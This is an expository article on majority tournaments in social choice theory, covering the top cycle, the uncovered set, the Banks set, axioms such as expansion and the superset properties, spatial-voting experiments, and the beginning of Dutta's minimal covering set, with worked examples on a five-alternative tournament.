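# The Uncovered Set and the Minimal Covering Set in Majority Tournaments

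## What is a majority tournament, and what should a rule for choosing from one do?

The uncovered set and the minimal covering set are two methods from social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions. Each takes the results of majority votes between every two options and returns a shortlist of the best options. Peter Fishburn and Nicholas Miller independently proposed the uncovered set in the late 1970s, and Bhaskar Dutta developed the minimal covering set from it in 1988. Both methods are usually applied to voting, but they also work for other pairwise comparisons, such as those in a round-robin sports competition or a decision with several criteria.

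Majority voting works well between two options. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that simple majority is the only method that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, never counts a vote against the option it supports, and leaves only ties that a single changed vote would break. With three options it can fail. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, gives the classic case, with three voters:

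| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | x | y | z |
| Second choice | y | z | x |
| Third choice | z | x | y |

Here x beats y by two votes to one, because voters 1 and 3 rank x higher. Voters 1 and 2 make y beat z, and voters 2 and 3 make z beat x. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. The French Enlightenment philosopher Condorcet discovered this, and an option that beats every other is now called a *Condorcet winner*. The obvious rule, choosing the Condorcet winner, gives no answer here because there isn't one.

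There can be a Condorcet winner even when other options form a circle. Suppose all three voters insert a fourth option v in second place. Then v beats x, y and z by two votes to one each, although no voter ranks it first. The other three options still form a circle, but the group can ignore it and choose v.

### Tournaments and tournament solutions

If the number of voters is odd and every voter ranks all the alternatives without ties, every pairwise vote has a winner. The result is a *tournament*, a finite set of alternatives in which exactly one of any two beats the other. Miller defends the no-ties assumption by arguing that ties are unlikely in large elections and that small committees often have a tie-breaking rule.

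A *tournament solution* is a rule that picks a non-empty set of alternatives from every tournament. The choice depends only on which alternatives beat which, not on their names or the size of each majority. When the rule chooses from a subset of the alternatives, only the comparisons within that subset count.

The rule returns a set because it sometimes cannot pick a single winner. In the circle above, renaming x as y, y as z and z as x leaves the tournament unchanged, so a rule that ignores names must treat all three alternatives alike. It must pick at least one, so it picks all three. A further step, such as a lottery or a chair's decision, must then choose one of them.

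One solution *refines* another if it always chooses a subset of what the other chooses, and the refinement is *strict* if its choice is sometimes smaller. Every tournament solution refines the trivial one that always returns every alternative.

### Every tournament can occur

McGarvey (1953), in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes*, proved that simple majority voting can produce any pattern of group preference. So every tournament, however complicated, arises from some collection of orderly individual rankings.

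The proof handles one pair at a time. Take five alternatives and suppose that a should beat b. Add two voters with these rankings:

- first voter: a, b, c, d, e
- second voter: e, d, c, a, b

Suppose two voters both prefer a to b but disagree on every other pair, so their votes on those pairs cancel. If we add two such voters for each of the other pairs, the desired alternative in every pair wins by two votes, because two voters agree on that pair and the rest split evenly. With m alternatives there are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so this needs m(m−1) voters. For five alternatives, that means 20 voters and ten majorities of 11 to 9. Adding one more voter makes the number odd without changing any result.

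Later work sharply reduced the number of voters needed. Miller reports that Stearns showed in 1959 that at most m+2 are required. But no fixed number of voters can produce every tournament once there are enough alternatives. *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan, 2026) reports that three voters can produce every tournament on up to seven alternatives, but not every one on eight. Five voters can produce every tournament on up to twelve alternatives, but not every one on 22.

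McGarvey's theorem justifies studying tournaments in the abstract. If a rule gives a bad result on some odd-looking tournament, it gives that result for some set of voters, so nobody can dismiss the example as one that majority voting could never generate. The theorem doesn't show how often cycles occur in real elections.

### The running example T5 and its top cycle

The tournament T5 has five alternatives and serves as the example throughout.

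| Alternative | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| a | b, d | c, e |
| b | c, e | a, d |
| c | a, d, e | b |
| d | b, e | a, c |
| e | a | b, c, d |

Three voters are enough to produce T5. Their rankings, from best to worst, are c, a, d, b, e for the first; e, a, d, b, c for the second; and b, c, d, e, a for the third. For example, the first two voters rank a above b, and the last two rank e above a. T5 has no Condorcet winner, because c has the most victories, with three, but loses to b.

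The *top cycle* is a simple extension of the Condorcet winner from a single alternative to a set. It is the smallest non-empty set whose members all beat everything outside the set. There is always exactly one such smallest set, because the sets with this property are nested. If two of them, B and C, were not nested, an alternative in B but not in C would have to both beat and lose to an alternative in C but not in B, which is impossible. Equivalently, an alternative is in the top cycle if it can reach every other alternative by a chain of victories (Moulin 1986).

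In T5, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d, d beats e, and e beats a. When every member of a set beats every alternative outside it, no outsider can beat a member. So if such a set contains b, it must also contain a, which beats b, then e, which beats a, and so on around the cycle. The top cycle of T5 therefore contains all five alternatives.

That is not much help to a group trying to decide, and the problem is general. Moulin describes a tournament in which n alternatives are ranked from first to last, and each beats those below it, except that the last beats the first. This puts every alternative in the top cycle, including the middle ones, which have no particular claim to be there. The top cycle can even contain an option that every voter ranks below the same alternative. In an example of Fishburn's that Moulin repeats, three voters rank four options, from best to worst, as pqrs, spqr and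 rspq. All three prefer p to q. But p beats q, q beats r, r beats s and s beats p, so q is in the top cycle. Smaller solutions exist, and theorists compare them using axioms, which are conditions that a reasonable rule might have to meet.

### Axioms about a fixed set of alternatives

*Neutrality* means that if someone renames the alternatives, the rule chooses the same ones under their new names. A neutral rule cannot favor an alternative because it is the status quo or is listed first on the ballot. Tournament solutions are neutral by definition.

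*Condorcet consistency* requires that if one alternative beats all others, the rule chooses only that alternative, since there is no need for a more complicated answer. If b is removed from T5, c beats everything that remains, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must choose only c from {a, c, d, e}.

*Monotonicity* means that a chosen alternative stays chosen if one of its defeats turns into a victory and nothing else changes. Suppose a rule chooses d from T5, where d loses to a. If enough voters move d above a to reverse that result, the rule must still choose d. Without monotonicity, an alternative could stop being chosen because it gained support.

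### Axioms about adding and removing alternatives

The set of alternatives can change, as when a candidate withdraws or a committee adds a late proposal, so several axioms compare the choices that a rule makes from different sets. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) motivates these axioms with the example of a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies but switches to brownies on hearing that chocolate mousse is also available, which most people would find odd.

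The traditional way to exclude it is *contraction*, which requires that an alternative chosen from a large set also be chosen from every smaller set that contains it. Moulin uses a three-way cycle to prove that no Condorcet-consistent rule satisfies contraction. If a rule chooses x from the cycle, contraction requires it to choose x from {x, z} too. But z beats x, so Condorcet consistency requires it to choose only z. The same contradiction arises for y and z, since each also loses to another alternative. Theorists therefore try to keep the axioms below instead.

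Whether a rule should satisfy any of these conditions is debatable. Amartya Sen, whose work on individual choice supplied much of this vocabulary, objected to imposing such conditions on rational choosers at all. In his example, a modest guest avoids taking the largest slice of cake, so the guest's choice reasonably depends on which other slices are on the plate. Brandt and Harrenstein answer that the guest is choosing between combinations of a slice and what it leaves for others, and that describing the options this way removes the apparent inconsistency.

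*Expansion* means that an alternative chosen from each of two sets is also chosen from their union. If a rule chooses a from {a, b, c} and from {a, d}, it must choose a from {a, b, c, d}, because merging the sets gives no new reason to reject a. Sen proved that contraction and expansion together hold exactly when the rule picks the best elements according to some fixed pairwise preference. Of the two conditions, expansion is the one that a tournament rule can satisfy.

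*Idempotence* means that applying the rule to its own chosen set returns the same set. If a rule chooses a, b, c and d from T5, it should choose all four when they are the only candidates. Otherwise, applying the rule again would shorten the group's shortlist, and the group would have no clear reason to stop after the first round. One could repeat the rule until nothing changes, but Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein warn in *Tournament Solutions* that this often destroys monotonicity.

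The next three axioms concern the effect of removing unchosen alternatives. Under the *weak superset property*, removing them never adds anything to the chosen set. Under *inheritance*, it never drops anything from the chosen set. Under the *strong superset property*, which many papers write as α̂, it leaves the chosen set unchanged. For example, if a rule chooses {a, b, c} from T5 and e is then removed, the weak superset property requires the new chosen set to be contained in {a, b, c}, inheritance requires it to contain {a, b, c}, and the strong superset property requires it to equal {a, b, c}.

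| Axiom | What the rule may choose from {a, b, c, d} |
|---|---|
| Weak superset property | any non-empty part of {a, b, c} |
| Inheritance | {a, b, c}, or all four |
| Strong superset property | {a, b, c} only |

The weak superset property means that removing e cannot cause d to be chosen, and inheritance means that it cannot cause a, b or c to be dropped. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) uses the name inheritance in the context of games, where a plausible action remains plausible after everyone has agreed to disregard the implausible ones. The same reasoning suits a committee that strikes out the losers before discussing the remaining options.

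The strong superset property is equivalent to the weak one plus inheritance. Brandt (2008) points out in *Minimal Stable Sets in Tournaments* that it is also equivalent to the weak one plus idempotence. To derive it from those two, let A be the full set, S(A) the chosen set, and B any set between them. By the weak superset property, S(B) lies inside S(A). Shrinking B to S(A) therefore removes only alternatives outside S(B), so the weak superset property applies again and S(S(A)) lies inside S(B). By idempotence, S(S(A)) is S(A), so S(A) and S(B) are equal. Together with monotonicity, the strong superset property also implies that reversing the result between two unchosen alternatives does not change the chosen set.

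The axiom γ̂ (read "gamma hat") works in the opposite direction, from small sets to large ones. If a rule chooses the same alternatives from two sets, it must choose exactly those alternatives from their union. For example, a rule that chooses {a, b, c} from both {a, b, c, d} and {a, b, c, e} must also choose {a, b, c} from T5. The idea is that if two subcommittees test the same shortlist against different rivals and both settle on it, the full committee should too.

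Despite the similar notation, γ̂ does not follow from expansion. Brandt and Harrenstein give a counterexample in which a rule chooses x from {x, y} and from {x, z}, y from {y, z}, and all three from {x, y, z}. Expansion holds because x is still chosen from the union of the two pairs that contain it. But γ̂ fails because x is the only choice from each of those pairs and not the only choice from their union.

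A solution that satisfies both the strong superset property and γ̂ is *stable*, meaning that it chooses a given set from each of two larger sets exactly when it chooses that set from their union. Brandt and Harrenstein proved that the strong superset property alone holds exactly when the rule's choices are the best ones according to some preference between sets of alternatives, which restores a version of Sen's result at the level of sets. Brandt, Seedig and colleagues (2020), in *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions*, note that if a rule is both stable and monotonic, no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking, provided voters count one set as better than another only if they like everything in the first at least as much as everything in the second. A voter who compares sets less cautiously might still gain.

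### Similar alternatives and balanced tournaments

A *component* is a group of alternatives that all have the same result against each alternative outside the group. In the circle where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, we can replace y with two versions, y₁ and y₂, that both lose to x and beat z. Then {y₁, y₂} is a component, whichever of the two beats the other.

*Composition-consistency* means that the rule chooses the best alternatives from the best components. In the example, the rule first treats the pair as a single alternative, which gives back the three-way circle, and every tournament solution chooses everything from that circle. It then chooses within the pair. If y₁ beats y₂ and the rule respects Condorcet winners, the final choice is x, y₁ and z. The main attraction of the axiom is that the extra version of y neither helps nor hurts x and z. *From Independence of Clones to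 Composition Consistency* (2025) treats the axiom as one of several barriers to strategic nomination, the practice of entering or withdrawing similar candidates to influence the result.

Candidates can be similar in the tournament or in voters' rankings, and Laffond and colleagues, who introduced the axiom in 1996, defined components separately for each. If every voter ranks a group of candidates next to each other, every ballot places each outsider above or below the whole group, so the group is also a component of the tournament. The reverse can fail, because two candidates may have the same majority results against all the others even if no voter ranks them next to each other.

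A tournament is regular if every alternative has as many victories as defeats. A rule satisfies *regularity* if it chooses all the alternatives in every regular tournament. The three-way circle is regular, but T5 is not, because c has three victories and e has one. If e beat c instead, every alternative would have two victories and two defeats, and a rule satisfying regularity would have to choose all five.

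A regular rule must choose every alternative when all of them have the same number of victories. This seems fair, though Brandt, Seedig and colleagues grant that regularity lacks the normative appeal of the other conditions. Alternatives with equal numbers of victories can still occupy different positions in a tournament. Chindelevitch and Harutyunyan examine tournaments on 23 alternatives in which each alternative beats exactly eleven others, and the number of alternatives beaten by both members of a pair is the same for every pair. Of these tournaments, 32 have no symmetry, meaning that every renaming of the alternatives except the trivial one changes the pattern of victories. Neutrality therefore allows a rule to choose only some of the alternatives in such a tournament, which regularity forbids.

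## What is the uncovered set, and why is it used in social choice?

The top cycle of T5 includes e, even though e beats only a. The case for e is weak, because c beats both a and e. The uncovered set leaves out any alternative x, such as e, for which some other alternative beats both x and everything x beats.

### Covering

An alternative x *covers* y if x beats y and everything that y beats. The *uncovered set* (UC) consists of the alternatives that no other alternative covers.

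In T5, c covers e, and there is no other case of covering. To check this, take each remaining alternative and look at the ones that beat it:

- a loses to c and e, but a beats b, and neither c nor e does.
- b loses to a and d, but b beats c, and neither a nor d does.
- c loses only to b, but c beats a, and b doesn't.
- d loses to a and c, but d beats e, which a doesn't beat, and b, which c doesn't beat.

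So the uncovered set of T5 is {a, b, c, d}.

Miller (2006), in *Alternate Definitions of the Covering Relation*, explains that for x to cover y, his 1980 definition required x to beat everything that y beats, while Fishburn's 1977 definition required everything that beats x to beat y too. The two definitions can differ when majorities tie, but they are equivalent in a tournament, which has no ties. Suppose x beats everything that y beats. Then y cannot beat x, since x would have to beat itself, so x beats y. If some z beats x, then y cannot beat z, since x would then beat z too, so z beats y. Similar reasoning proves the converse.

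UC is never empty. If x covers y, then x beats y and everything that y beats, so x has more victories than y. An alternative with the most victories, such as c in T5, is therefore uncovered. Every alternative outside UC is also covered by a member of UC. Moving repeatedly from an alternative to one that covers it increases the number of victories each time, so the process must end at an uncovered alternative. Because covering is transitive, that alternative covers the starting one.

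### The two-step rule

An alternative is in the uncovered set (UC) exactly when, for every other alternative, it either beats that alternative or beats a third one that does. Miller proved this in 1977, and this characterization is often the easiest way to work with the set.

Suppose alternative y beats alternative x. If y also beats everything that x beats, then y covers x. Otherwise x beats some z that y doesn't beat, which means that z beats y, so x reaches y in two steps. So y fails to cover x exactly when x can reach y in two steps, and x is uncovered when it can reach every alternative that beats it in two steps.

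In T5, d beats b and e directly. It reaches a through e and c through b, so d is uncovered. But e needs at least three steps to reach c (e beats a, a beats b, and b beats c), so e is covered.

The rule also shows that UC lies inside the top cycle. Members of the top cycle can reach every other alternative by some chain of victories, and members of UC can do it in one or two steps. UC can be much smaller than the top cycle. In Moulin's example, each alternative in a ranking beats all those below it, except that the last beats the first. The top cycle then contains everything, but UC contains only the first, the second and the last. The second alternative covers every alternative from the third to the second-to-last. The last alternative is in UC because it beats the first, which beats all the others.

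If there is a Condorcet winner, it covers everything else and is the only member of UC. Otherwise, no member of UC beats all the others, so UC has at least three members. Moulin proves this by contradiction. Suppose x is in UC and beats every other member, but is not a Condorcet winner. Let B be the set of alternatives that beat x. None of them is in UC. Choose an alternative w that is uncovered when only the members of B are available. Then w reaches everything else in B in at most two steps. It also beats x, and x beats every other alternative outside B, so w reaches those in at most two steps too. By the two-step rule, w is in UC, which contradicts the fact that no member of B is in UC.

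There is no other restriction on what the uncovered set can look like. For any tournament without a Condorcet winner, Moulin constructs a larger tournament whose uncovered set is the original tournament. He adds a copy of each alternative. The copies beat one another in the same pattern as the originals, each copy beats its own original, and each original beats all the other copies. Applied to T5, this construction gives ten alternatives, of which a, b, c, d and e are uncovered. The alternative e is uncovered because it beats the copy of c, which beats c. Applying UC again to those five removes e, so UC is not idempotent.

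### Options that every voter ranks below another

An option is *Pareto-dominated* if there is another option that every voter ranks above it. Choosing such an option is hard to defend, because everyone would prefer the other one. UC never contains a Pareto-dominated option, whereas the top cycle can.

Suppose every voter ranks x above y. Then x beats y. If y beats some z, a majority ranks y above z. Every voter in that majority ranks x above y, and therefore above z, so x beats z. Since x beats y and everything y beats, x covers y.

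In Fishburn's example, with the rankings pqrs, spqr and rspq, q beats only r. Since p beats both q and r, p covers q. The uncovered set is {p, r, s}.

The converse is false, because one alternative can cover another without every voter preferring it. In the three-voter election that produces T5, c covers e even though one voter ranks e first and c last, so UC can exclude a voter's favorite option. A tournament solution can't exclude only the Pareto-dominated options in every election, because it uses only the majority relation and not the voters' full rankings. Brandt and colleagues report a 2014 theorem by Brandt and Geist that UC is the largest tournament solution that never chooses a Pareto-dominated option. A tournament solution therefore avoids these options in every election exactly when it refines UC.

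An adaptation of McGarvey's construction shows why. Suppose x covers y in some tournament. We want an election that produces this tournament and in which every voter ranks x above y. As before, we add voters in pairs who agree on the result we want and cancel each other out elsewhere, but now every voter ranks x above y. There are three cases:

- If z beats both x and y, or loses to both, we add two voters who rank x directly above y and agree about how z compares with them.
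- If x beats z and z beats y, we add two voters who both rank x, z and y in that order, one of them at the top of the ballot and the other at the bottom.
- The remaining case, in which y beats z and z beats x, can't occur because x covers y.

For pairs that involve neither x nor y, the original construction works if both voters place x directly above y. So a rule that chooses y from this tournament chooses a Pareto-dominated option in at least one election.

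### Strategic voting on agendas

Legislatures often vote on proposals two at a time in a fixed order, or *agenda*. Under the *amendment procedure*, the first two proposals face each other, the winner faces the third, and so on until one is left. Strategic voters look ahead to where each choice will lead, so they sometimes vote against the proposal they prefer in the current pair.

Consider T5 with the order c against a, then the winner against d, then against b, and finally against e. If everyone votes sincerely, c beats a and d, then loses to b, which beats e. So b wins. With strategic voters the winner is d, as we can see by working backward:

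1. In the last vote, b, c and d would all beat e, while a would lose to it.
2. In the vote against b, keeping d leads to d, which a majority prefers to b. Keeping c leads to c, and keeping a leads to e, and a majority prefers b to either. So only d can survive this vote.
3. In the vote against d, keeping c or a would therefore lead to b. A majority prefers d to b, so d survives.
4. The first vote makes no difference, and d wins.

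Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast found a shortcut. We list the alternatives in reverse order, starting with the one that enters the voting last. We keep the first, then go down the list and keep each alternative only if it beats everything kept so far. The last one kept is the winner. In the example the list is e, b, d, a, c. We keep e, then b, which beats e, and then d, which beats both. We drop a because it loses to e and c because it loses to b, so d wins.

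The shortcut makes it easy to see why the winner is always in UC. The winner beats every other alternative on the kept list. Each dropped alternative lost to something on that list, so it lost either to the winner or to an alternative the winner beats. The winner therefore reaches every other alternative in at most two steps.

Shepsle and Weingast (1981) concluded that the way an agenda is built limits what a majority can choose. Their 1984 article, *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions*, makes the limit precise for a group that starts with a proposal y already on the floor. Someone who controls the rest of the agenda can get x chosen instead exactly when y doesn't cover x. To find the winner, go through the agenda from last to first, keeping each proposal that beats all those already kept. The last one kept wins. If y covers x, then y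 beats x and everything that x beats, so if x is the last proposal kept before y is considered, y beats all the kept proposals and wins. If y doesn't cover x, then either x beats y directly, or x beats some z that beats y, in which case x wins if z is scheduled last. These results assume that voters know each other's preferences and that the whole order is fixed before voting starts.

Some members of UC cannot win under any agenda. Banks proved in *Sophisticated Voting Outcomes and Agenda Control* (1985) that an alternative can win under strategic voting exactly when it is at the top of some maximal transitive set. A set of alternatives is *transitive* if the results within it contain no cycles, so that its members form a ranking. A transitive set is *maximal* if adding any other alternative would create a cycle. The alternatives that can win make up the *Banks set*.

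T5, under different labels, is the first example in Banks's article. Its Banks set equals its uncovered set:

| Alternative | A maximal transitive set that it heads, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| a | a, d, b |
| b | b, c, e |
| c | c, a, d |
| d | d, b, e |
| e | none, because c can always join above it |

So whoever sets the agenda in T5 can get any of a, b, c and d chosen, but not e.

In larger tournaments the Banks set can be smaller than UC. Brandt and colleagues give an example with seven alternatives. One of them, x, beats u, v and w, which form a cycle. The other three all beat x, but each loses to a different one of u, v and w and beats the other two. So x reaches all three in two steps and is in UC. Because of the cycle, a transitive set with x at the top can contain at most two of u, v and w. For any two of them, some alternative beats both and also beats x, so it can be added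 at the top. So x is never at the top of a maximal transitive set, and no agenda makes it win.

### Competition between two parties

Suppose that two parties each choose one alternative as their platform, care only about winning, and know the majority results. A party that runs on a covered alternative would do at least as well with the alternative that covers it, whatever the other party does. In T5, for example, a party can compare c with e:

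| Other party's platform | Result of running on c | Result of running on e |
|---|---|---|
| a | win | win |
| b | loss | loss |
| c | tie | loss |
| d | win | loss |
| e | win | tie |

Game theorists say that c *weakly dominates* e, because c is never worse and sometimes better. Miller notes that covering is exactly this relation between platforms. Gary Cox argued in 1987 that candidates who avoid dominated strategies will therefore stay inside the uncovered set. The argument doesn't identify a winning platform, since each member of UC loses to some other member unless there is a Condorcet winner. It is also weakened by the fact that c isn't better than e in every case, so a party that is certain its opponent will choose b loses nothing by choosing e.

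### Moulin's characterization

The arguments from agendas and elections rely on assumptions about how people behave. Moulin gave a purely axiomatic argument in 1986. He proved that UC is the finest tournament solution satisfying Condorcet consistency, neutrality and expansion, meaning that every other solution satisfying these axioms chooses every member of UC.

The uncovered set satisfies expansion because if x reaches everything in each of two sets in at most two steps, it also reaches everything in their union in at most two steps.

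For the other half of the proof, take any rule that satisfies the axioms and any x in UC. For each alternative y that x beats, Condorcet consistency requires the rule to choose x from {x, y}. For each y that beats x, there is a z, by the two-step rule, such that x beats z and z beats y. Then {x, y, z} is a three-way cycle, and neutrality requires the rule to choose all three. These pairs and triples together contain every alternative, so by expansion the rule must choose x from the whole tournament.

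For d in T5, the sets are {b, d}, {d, e}, {a, d, e} and {b, c, d}. Any rule that satisfies the axioms chooses d from each of these sets, so it must choose d from T5.

The theorem implies that a rule that sometimes chooses fewer alternatives than UC must violate neutrality, Condorcet consistency, or expansion. Tournament solutions are neutral by definition, and few people would give up Condorcet consistency, so choosing a smaller set usually means giving up expansion. The Banks set, for example, is sometimes smaller than UC and satisfies the other two axioms, so it must violate expansion.

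Whether this is a serious loss depends on how convincing expansion is. Expansion requires that an alternative chosen from each of two groups also be chosen from the combined group, which seems harmless. The proof uses it to put d in the choice set based on separate small contests, none of which tests d against all its rivals together. Someone who thinks the combined contest can give new reasons for rejecting d will not accept the axiom.

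A stronger version of expansion leads back to the top cycle. It requires that if a rule's choices from two sets overlap, the rule must choose all of them from the union of the sets. Moulin shows that the top cycle is the finest solution that satisfies this axiom, neutrality, and Condorcet consistency. In Fishburn's example, {p, r, s} and {q, r, s} are both three-way circles, so a rule must choose everything from each. These choices overlap, so the stronger axiom requires the rule to choose all four options from the union, including the Pareto-dominated q. Ordinary expansion requires only r and s, which are chosen from both sets.

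### Estimates and experiments in spatial voting

Political scientists became interested in the uncovered set partly because it might explain why real legislatures seem much more stable than some voting models imply. In a *spatial model*, policies are points on a plane, with one policy question on each axis. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. There is almost never a Condorcet winner, and the theorems of Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield imply that the top cycle usually fills the whole plane. A series of majority votes could then lead from any policy to any other.

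The uncovered set's size and shape were hard to calculate, but McKelvey proved that it lies within a circle that has the same center as the *yolk* and four times its radius. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches every *median line*, which is a line with at most half of the ideal points on either side.

Bianco, Jeliazkov and Sened (2004), in *The Uncovered Set and the Limits of Legislative Action*, estimated the uncovered set by computer. Their method replaces the plane with a grid of points. For each point x and each point y that beats it, the program searches for a point z that beats y but loses to x. If there is none, y covers x, and the program removes x. It starts with a coarse grid, then repeats the search on finer grids near the remaining points.

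Their estimates of the uncovered set for the US House of Representatives were larger than expected and off-center, toward the majority party. Miller (2006), in *In Search of the Uncovered Set*, explained both findings with simulations. When he drew ideal points at random from a bell-shaped distribution, he estimated that the uncovered set would take up only about 0.7% of the area containing nearly all the voters for a body of 101 members, and 0.2% for one of 435. But real legislators form two party clusters, which makes the yolk much larger. In the House data, the uncovered set took up about 5% of the *Pareto set*, the policies that aren't Pareto-dominated. The clusters also push the yolk toward the majority party, so the uncovered set moves to the other side if a few seats change hands and the majority flips.

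Miller also found that the grid causes small errors. If the only points that cover a policy lie between grid points, the program wrongly counts that policy as uncovered. As a result, some estimated sets extend slightly past their true edges, though a finer grid reduces the problem.

Researchers have used experiments to test whether people choose policies in the uncovered set. Bianco, Kam and colleagues review this work in *The uncovered set and its applications*, including a reanalysis of a committee experiment that Morris Fiorina and Charles Plott published in 1978, before the uncovered set was well known. Fiorina and Plott had compared 16 theories and found that none predicted the results well in one series of sessions. In that series, 12 of the 15 committees chose a policy inside the uncovered set, and another came very close.

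Bianco, Lynch and colleagues then ran new experiments with groups of five and 35 in *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule* (2008). Each participant received an ideal point and earned more money the closer the final policy was to it. Voting started from a policy outside the Pareto set. The organizers picked a participant at random to propose a policy, and the group voted on the proposal and then on whether to continue. The groups of five used computers and could send unlimited anonymous messages. The groups of 35 used paper and could communicate little or not at all.

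There were two arrangements of ideal points for each group size. In the small groups, moving a single ideal point reduced the uncovered set from about 64% of the Pareto set to 18%. In the large groups, switching a few participants from one cluster to the other changed which cluster had the majority. The review gives the results of the 103 sessions:

| Arrangement | Sessions | Inside the Pareto set | Inside the uncovered set | Inside it or within one grid unit |
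|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, large uncovered set | 28 | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) | 28 (100%) |
| Five people, small uncovered set | 28 | 26 (93%) | 17 (61%) | 21 (75%) |
| 35 people, first arrangement | 25 | 25 (100%) | 10 (40%) | 16 (64%) |
| 35 people, second arrangement | 22 | 22 (100%) | 10 (45%) | 13 (59%) |

In total, 65 of the 103 outcomes were inside the uncovered set, and 78 were inside it or very close. The perfect score in the first row is weak evidence, because the uncovered set contained most of the plausible policies. The second row is more informative, because 17 of the 28 outcomes were in the uncovered set, compared with about five if groups had picked points in the Pareto set at random. In the large groups, more than half the outcomes were outside it. The uncovered set therefore predicts where outcomes tend to be, but it doesn't set a firm limit on them.

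A follow-up study compared the uncovered set with a rival prediction, that outcomes cluster around the *strong point*, the policy that the fewest other policies beat. The researchers divided the plane into four quadrants around the strong point. If outcomes only clustered around that point, each quadrant should contain about a quarter of them. Instead, quadrants that contained more of the uncovered set had more outcomes, a result significant at the 1% level. The test uses only each outcome's direction from the strong point, not its distance.

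Bianco, Kam and colleagues also applied the method to real legislatures. In the US Senate's 1974 debate on federal aid to education, the Democratic leadership's bill was well outside the estimated uncovered set. After several amendments, the final version was inside it, but outside the uncovered set calculated for the majority party alone. This suggests that the whole chamber's preferences mattered more than the majority party's. Another possible explanation, the supermajority needed to end debate, was hard to rule out because the policies it predicted overlapped heavily with the uncovered set. Bianco, Kam and colleagues argued that the Senate wouldn't have passed so many amendments if the supermajority requirement had determined the outcome.

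They studied a 1996 reform in Israel that gave voters separate ballots for prime minister and parliament. Before the reform, the estimated uncovered set of the parliament was a single point, the position of the Labor Party. Afterward it was much larger because more small parties won seats, although voters' positions had changed only slightly. Both studies depend on estimates of legislators' or parties' positions, which are less certain than the ideal points assigned in a laboratory.

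The most serious challenge to the laboratory evidence is Sauermann's (2021) argument, in *Prosociality in Majority Decisions*, that participants might be looking for a fair outcome, which often happens to be in the uncovered set. He ran committee experiments that kept the uncovered set the same but changed which policies paid everyone about equally. According to the American Political Science Association's summary of the paper, 94% of decisions were in the uncovered set when the equal-payoff policies were inside it, but only 4% were when those policies were outside it.

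A defender of the uncovered set could reply that Sauermann calculated it from the money payoffs. If participants also care about equality, their real preferences are different, and so is the uncovered set. But this reply makes the theory harder to test, because researchers would have to measure how much people care about fairness before predicting what a group will choose.

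## How does the uncovered set generate the minimal covering set?

The uncovered set of T5 is {a, b, c, d}, but d belongs to it only because of e. The alternative a beats b and d, but it doesn't cover d because d beats e and a doesn't. However, e is itself the only alternative outside the uncovered set. Without e, a covers d, and the uncovered set shrinks to {a, b, c}.

So withdrawing a losing alternative can eliminate a winner, which violates inheritance. The same example shows that UC is not idempotent, since applying it to {a, b, c, d} returns {a, b, c}. Any rule that satisfies inheritance is also idempotent, because removing every unchosen alternative leaves exactly the chosen set, and the rule must then choose all of it again.

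Moulin notes that UC satisfies the weak superset property. Each alternative outside UC is covered by some member of UC, and that member still covers it after other unchosen alternatives are removed. The weak superset property and idempotence together imply the strong superset property, so UC lacks the strong property only because it isn't idempotent. The obvious repair is to make it idempotent.

### Applying the uncovered set repeatedly

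Applying UC repeatedly until it removes no more alternatives gives the *iterated uncovered set*. In T5, the first round removes e, the second removes d, and the third removes nothing, so the result is {a, b, c}.

The repetition makes sense for two parties choosing platforms. Platform d's only advantage over a is that it beats e. But c weakly dominates e, so neither party has a good reason to run on e. Once both parties rule out e, a does at least as well as d against every remaining platform and better against a and d.

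The order of removal does not affect the final set. Airiau (2009), in the lecture slides *Introduction to Tournaments*, states that removing covered alternatives one at a time leads to the same set as removing them in rounds. This is because covering is transitive. If x covers y and we remove x because z covers it, then z also covers y, so y is still covered after x is removed.

Strategic voting on an ordinary agenda doesn't always lead to the iterated uncovered set. For example, the amendment procedure can elect d in T5. In *A social choice function implementable via backward induction*, Coughlan and Le Breton constructed another procedure made up of two-way votes, and its outcome under strategic voting always lies in that set.

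The repair has a cost, which a tournament from Airiau's slides helps to show. It has six alternatives, so call it T6:

| Alternative | Beats | Loses to |
|---|---|---|
| x | y, y′, z′ | z, x′ |
| y | z, x′, z′ | x, y′ |
| z | x, x′, y′ | y, z′ |
| x′ | x, z′ | y, z, y′ |
| y′ | y, x′ | x, z, z′ |
| z′ | z, y′ | x, y, x′ |

This is close to Moulin's construction, in which each copy beats its own original and loses to the other originals, but here the cycle among the copies runs in the opposite direction from the cycle among the originals. So no alternative in T6 covers another, and the iterated uncovered set contains all six.

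Now suppose that x′ gains support and beats y′ instead of losing to it. Nothing else changes, but the repeated rounds now remove all three copies:

1. y′ now beats only y, so x covers it.
2. With y′ gone, z′ beats only z, so y covers it.
3. With z′ gone, x′ beats only x, so z covers it.

The result is {x, y, z}. x′ was in the iterated set before it won an extra contest but is not in it afterward, which violates monotonicity. Brandt and colleagues warn that repeating a rule can cause this problem. UC itself is monotonic, because an alternative that wins an extra contest keeps all its existing one-step and two-step routes.

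The weak superset property also fails. Suppose we add to T6 a seventh alternative, w, which beats x and all three copies but loses to y and z. Then w covers x′. Once x′ is removed, x covers y′, then y covers z′, and then z covers w, so the iterated uncovered set is again {x, y, z}. But removing w, which was not chosen, restores T6, where the rule chooses all six alternatives, including the three copies it did not choose when w was present.

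### Objections from inside the chosen set

Brandt and Fischer (2008), in *Computing the Minimal Covering Set*, present Dutta's solution as a way around these defects. Instead of starting from the whole tournament and repeatedly removing alternatives, Dutta (1988), in *Covering sets and a new Condorcet choice correspondence*, started from a proposed shortlist and asked whether it can be defended against each alternative left out.

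For a set B, this gives two conditions:

- *External stability*: if we add any single outsider x to B, some member of B covers x in the resulting tournament.
- *Internal stability*: no member of B covers another when only the members of B are available, so UC(B) = B.

A set that satisfies external stability is a *covering set*. Dutta proved that every tournament has exactly one smallest covering set, which lies inside all the others. This is the *minimal covering set* (MC).

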